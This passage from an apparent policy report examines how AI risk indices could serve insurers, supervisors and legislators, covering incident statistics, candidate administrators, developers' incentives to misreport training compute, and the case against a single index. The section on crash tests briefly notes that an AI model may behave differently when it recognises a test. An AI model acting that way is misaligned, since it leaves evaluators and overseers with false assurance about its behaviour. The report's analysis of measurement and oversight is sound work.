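Now suppose the count drops from 8 to 4 the following year. A minister would announce that serious AI incidents had halved, but the drop could easily be luck. If nothing had changed, each of the 12 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance that 4 or fewer would fall in the second is 19 per cent.

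To show at the usual standard of evidence that incidents had halved, the index would need about 28 incidents followed by 14 over an equal period. If incidents fell from 8 a year to 4, collecting that many would take seven years. Shared faults could lengthen this, because one bad model update could cause several incidents at once, making the true uncertainty interval wider than the formula gives.

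The administrator could also count milder incidents. With 800 a year, the interval is only about 7 per cent either way. This helps if mild and serious incidents rise and fall together, which nobody has shown for AI.

### Checking the index against losses

Small numbers also limit the test that would matter most to insurers, whether a score predicts claims. An insurer could record each client's score at the start of a year and compare it with the client's claims at the end. Suppose the better-scoring half of its clients have a true claim rate of 0.5 per cent and the other half 1.5 per cent. With 1,000 clients, the insurer would expect two or three claims from one half and seven or eight from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10,000 clients, it would expect 25 and 75, a difference that chance would be very unlikely to produce.

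Few insurers, if any, have 10,000 clients with explicit AI cover, so they would have to pool their records, which cyber insurers mostly didn't do. AI measures are further from meeting this requirement than any other. Meeting it would first take an organisation to collect the claims, and then better statistics.

### Governance

IOSCO's principles for financial benchmarks already describe most of what an administrator should do, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, consulting on changes and planning for the end of the index. For AI, the hard part is finding an administrator who is independent of the developers but can get access to their models.

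NIST is the obvious American candidate. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a neutral testing service that keeps its test data hidden and will publish each model's name, scores and their uncertainty. The programme launched in July with three tests and results from one model. Developers volunteer their models, so a company that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

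NIST's AI centre also has the job of promoting American AI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists the centre's aims, which include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and shaping the international environment for the same purpose. NIST has said that the centre will keep advocating for US interests in the international network. Investors accept the CPI largely because the BLS has no task of making inflation look low. A European insurer could fairly ask whether a centre that promotes American AI would publish an unfavourable figure for an American model.

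Britain's candidate is the National Physical Laboratory, its national measurement institute. The laboratory's position paper, *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, argues that such institutes should lead in this field. The laboratory's Centre for AI Measurement, due to launch on 10 November 2026, works on defining what a test measures and quantifying uncertainty. The government awarded the work directly, and the procurement notice, Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), gives its value as £10.5 million over four years. That is about £2.6 million a year, a small fraction of Arena's revenue. The centre would be independent, but it probably couldn't afford to test every leading model.

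China is building its own system for measuring AI. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) reported a guideline from the market regulator and the state planning agency. Li's *China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality* (2026) reported that it includes national measurement standards and dedicated centres for 14 sectors. If each government measures AI its own way, an international insurer may face two official figures for one model, as inflation traders faced two for October 2025.

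MLCommons could run an index sooner than any government. In February 2026 it announced an assurance programme with private AI benchmarks and a simple risk label for non-specialists. Developers could take practice tests while they tune a model and official tests when they finish. Practice tests are useful, but they also let developers learn what scores well, as private testing does on Arena. The programme's backers include Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, and MLCommons itself argues that evidence is more credible when it doesn't come from the system's seller. It would have to keep its developer members away from the results, much as PERILS keeps its shareholders away from each other's claims.

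The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees from the industry. This would avoid the conflict of interest in credit ratings. But the fee would be opt-in, so the scheme has the same gap as NIST's programme. A related proposal in Tech Policy Press would pay assessors from an independently run fund, with published rules on who qualifies.

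No candidate is good at everything. For test scores, a publicly funded measurement institute with no mandate to promote AI looks best. For losses, a compiler like PCS or PERILS is the natural choice, since insurers already trust both with their claims data and neither sells AI.

The administrator needs rules for errors and gaps. Supervisors want the best current figure and contracts need a final one, so the administrator should publish a monitoring series that it keeps revising and a contract series that it closes on a set date. The two also need different fallbacks. If a developer withdraws a model halfway through testing, the monitoring series should show a gap, unlike the VIX, which repeats its last value. The contract series needs a formula that both sides can calculate themselves. The administrator should also keep the original submissions for an outside auditor, which PERILS does not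 do.

Standards bodies are working on the narrower problem of how to test AI. NIST's AI centre wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". MLCommons is helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard on what makes an AI benchmark useful. In November 2026 the centre also asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. These documents mostly cover how to run a test. The international network's guide leaves out how to interpret the result, test agents and measure a model's tendency to misbehave, which are the parts an insurer would care about. The administrator of an AI index could adopt IOSCO's rules on running an index now, without waiting for the testing standards.

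### When manipulation pays

Someone who can influence an index has a financial reason to do so when:

gain from moving the index > cost of moving it + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

A bank that helped set LIBOR could gain millions by submitting a false rate, at almost no expense and with little chance of being caught. An AI developer near a legal threshold is in the same position.

Take the developer whose model used 1.04 × 10^25 operations and which could report 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, by reclassifying some of its work. Suppose that the duties for large models would cost it €3 million and the paperwork for the reclassification would cost €50,000. For a small company the maximum fine is €15 million. Lying pays unless the chance of getting caught and fined the maximum exceeds:

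(3 − 0.05) ÷ 15 = 19.7%

A developer with worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so a 1 per cent chance of that fine would be enough to deter it. Small developers therefore need closer watching, but regulators have the least time for them. Reputational damage adds to the penalty for both large and small developers, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

The developer could also avoid the duties honestly by training the model with 5 per cent fewer operations. The model would be slightly worse, but no fine would apply, so legislators have to discourage this by reducing the gain from staying below the threshold. If the duties phased in from nothing at 5 × 10^24 operations to the full €3 million at 1.5 × 10^25, the false report would save only €240,000, and a 1.3 per cent chance of the maximum fine would deter it. The Commission's power to designate a model below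 the threshold also reduces the gain, if developers expect the Commission to use it.

Each of the usual defences changes one term in the condition. Publishing every submission reduces the gain, and keeping tasks secret raises the cost. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a chemistry-risk test that the data company Scale AI made for government agencies. For a subject like chemistry risks, secrecy also keeps dangerous questions from the public. The administrator should still show the tasks to an auditor and publish them after retiring them.

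Mandatory reporting is meant for companies that wouldn't otherwise disclose AI incidents. Agarwal and Nene found, in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (2025), that most jurisdictions have no legal mandate, common classification or standard procedure for reporting such incidents. When reporting is voluntary, companies that report honestly look worse than those that don't report. A mandate with fines reverses this, but only if someone checks the reports against lawsuits, insurance claims and customer complaints.

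Limiting each source's weight reduces how far a dishonest source can move the index. If one developer's reports make up a quarter of an incident index and it hides half of its incidents, the index falls by 12.5 per cent. With a 5 per cent limit, it falls by 2.5 per cent. But a few developers supply most of the models that businesses use, so an index with a 5 per cent limit per developer would mostly describe developers with few customers. The limit therefore suits test suites and judges better than developers.

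### Which measures are ready for which use

| Use | What the use needs most | AI measures that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | A stated quantity, date and margin of error | Epoch's index, METR's time horizons, Arena |
| Monitoring | Comparable history, visible gaps, exposure data for harm | Epoch's index for capability, none for harm |
| Pricing and capital models | Exposure data and a tested link to losses | None, though tests may justify discounts |
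| Legal triggers | A figure that companies can work out beforehand, and a right to contest it | Training computation in the EU |
| Settling contracts | Final values, a fallback, inputs that are costly to move | None |

Epoch's index is fit for monitoring because it keeps old tests, publishes its code and gives the probability that one model is better than another. A supervisor can tolerate its revisions. The Artificial Analysis index changes its tests too often for monitoring unless it runs the old and new versions in parallel for a time, and Gray Swan's series of cheating rates has only just begun. Journalists can use the OECD's incident count in a newspaper if they explain that it includes warnings from politicians, but few will explain this.

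Training computation is a poor sign of danger but a fairly good legal trigger, at least in the EU. Laws in California and New York meet less of the requirement for a legal trigger because they give developers no way to contest the number.

The first AI measure to settle contracts will probably be a simple one, such as the number of hours a named AI model was unavailable. Some bonds already pay out on cloud outages, and this index would work the same way. It would leave its users with a lot of basis risk, because it would miss harm done by a model that was running normally but giving bad advice. But both parties would know exactly what the contract covered.

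### The case against a single AI index

AI risk is several risks with no common unit. That is the main objection to a single number for it, like the VIX for market fear, though many people would like one. Suppose an index tracks fraud, harm from chatbots and the danger of a catastrophic cyberattack, and all three start at 100. Fraud and chatbot harm then fall to 70 while the cyber danger rises to 160. With equal weights, the index stays at 100. With half the weight on cyber danger it rises to 115, and with a tenth it falls to 79. The consumer price index also averages unlike things, but its weights come from what people spend, and nobody has an equivalent for weighing a stolen pension against a teenager's death.

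A single figure also looks more exact than it is. Officials fought over less than one point in the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking. And developers would work on whichever component was easiest to improve. AIUC seems to have had some of this in mind when it asked for exposure measures "without creating a single universal metric". It also warned, fairly, that reliance on a few testing methods could become "a source of correlated false confidence", though it sells one of those methods itself. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) goes further towards variety by helping each organisation build an assessment for its own needs, but these assessments don't help anyone compare organisations. ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026) takes a middle course and examines whether AI benchmarks could be graded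 by a system's complexity and context.

Supporters of a single index reply, probably correctly, that ministers and company boards will use one number whatever statisticians advise. If nobody gives them a good one, they will use a capability ranking or the count of training operations.

They can also argue that optimising for a test is sometimes what the public wants. MLCommons cites crash tests for new cars. In one large market, the market share of five-star models rose from almost nothing to more than 86 per cent over several decades. That rise shows that manufacturers learned to pass the test, but not by itself that fewer people died. Still, a crash test is a real crash, so a car built to pass it is likely to protect people on the road. An AI test usually measures harm less directly, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

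The objection about units is the strongest, and it is a reason to build several narrow indices, each in its own unit. A headline average would be harmless in commentary if its components appeared next to it, but it should not be used in laws, premiums or contracts. Insurers are a partial exception, because the losses they pay for are already measured in dollars. A single total of insured AI losses would make sense for them, although it would leave out harm to victims without insurance.
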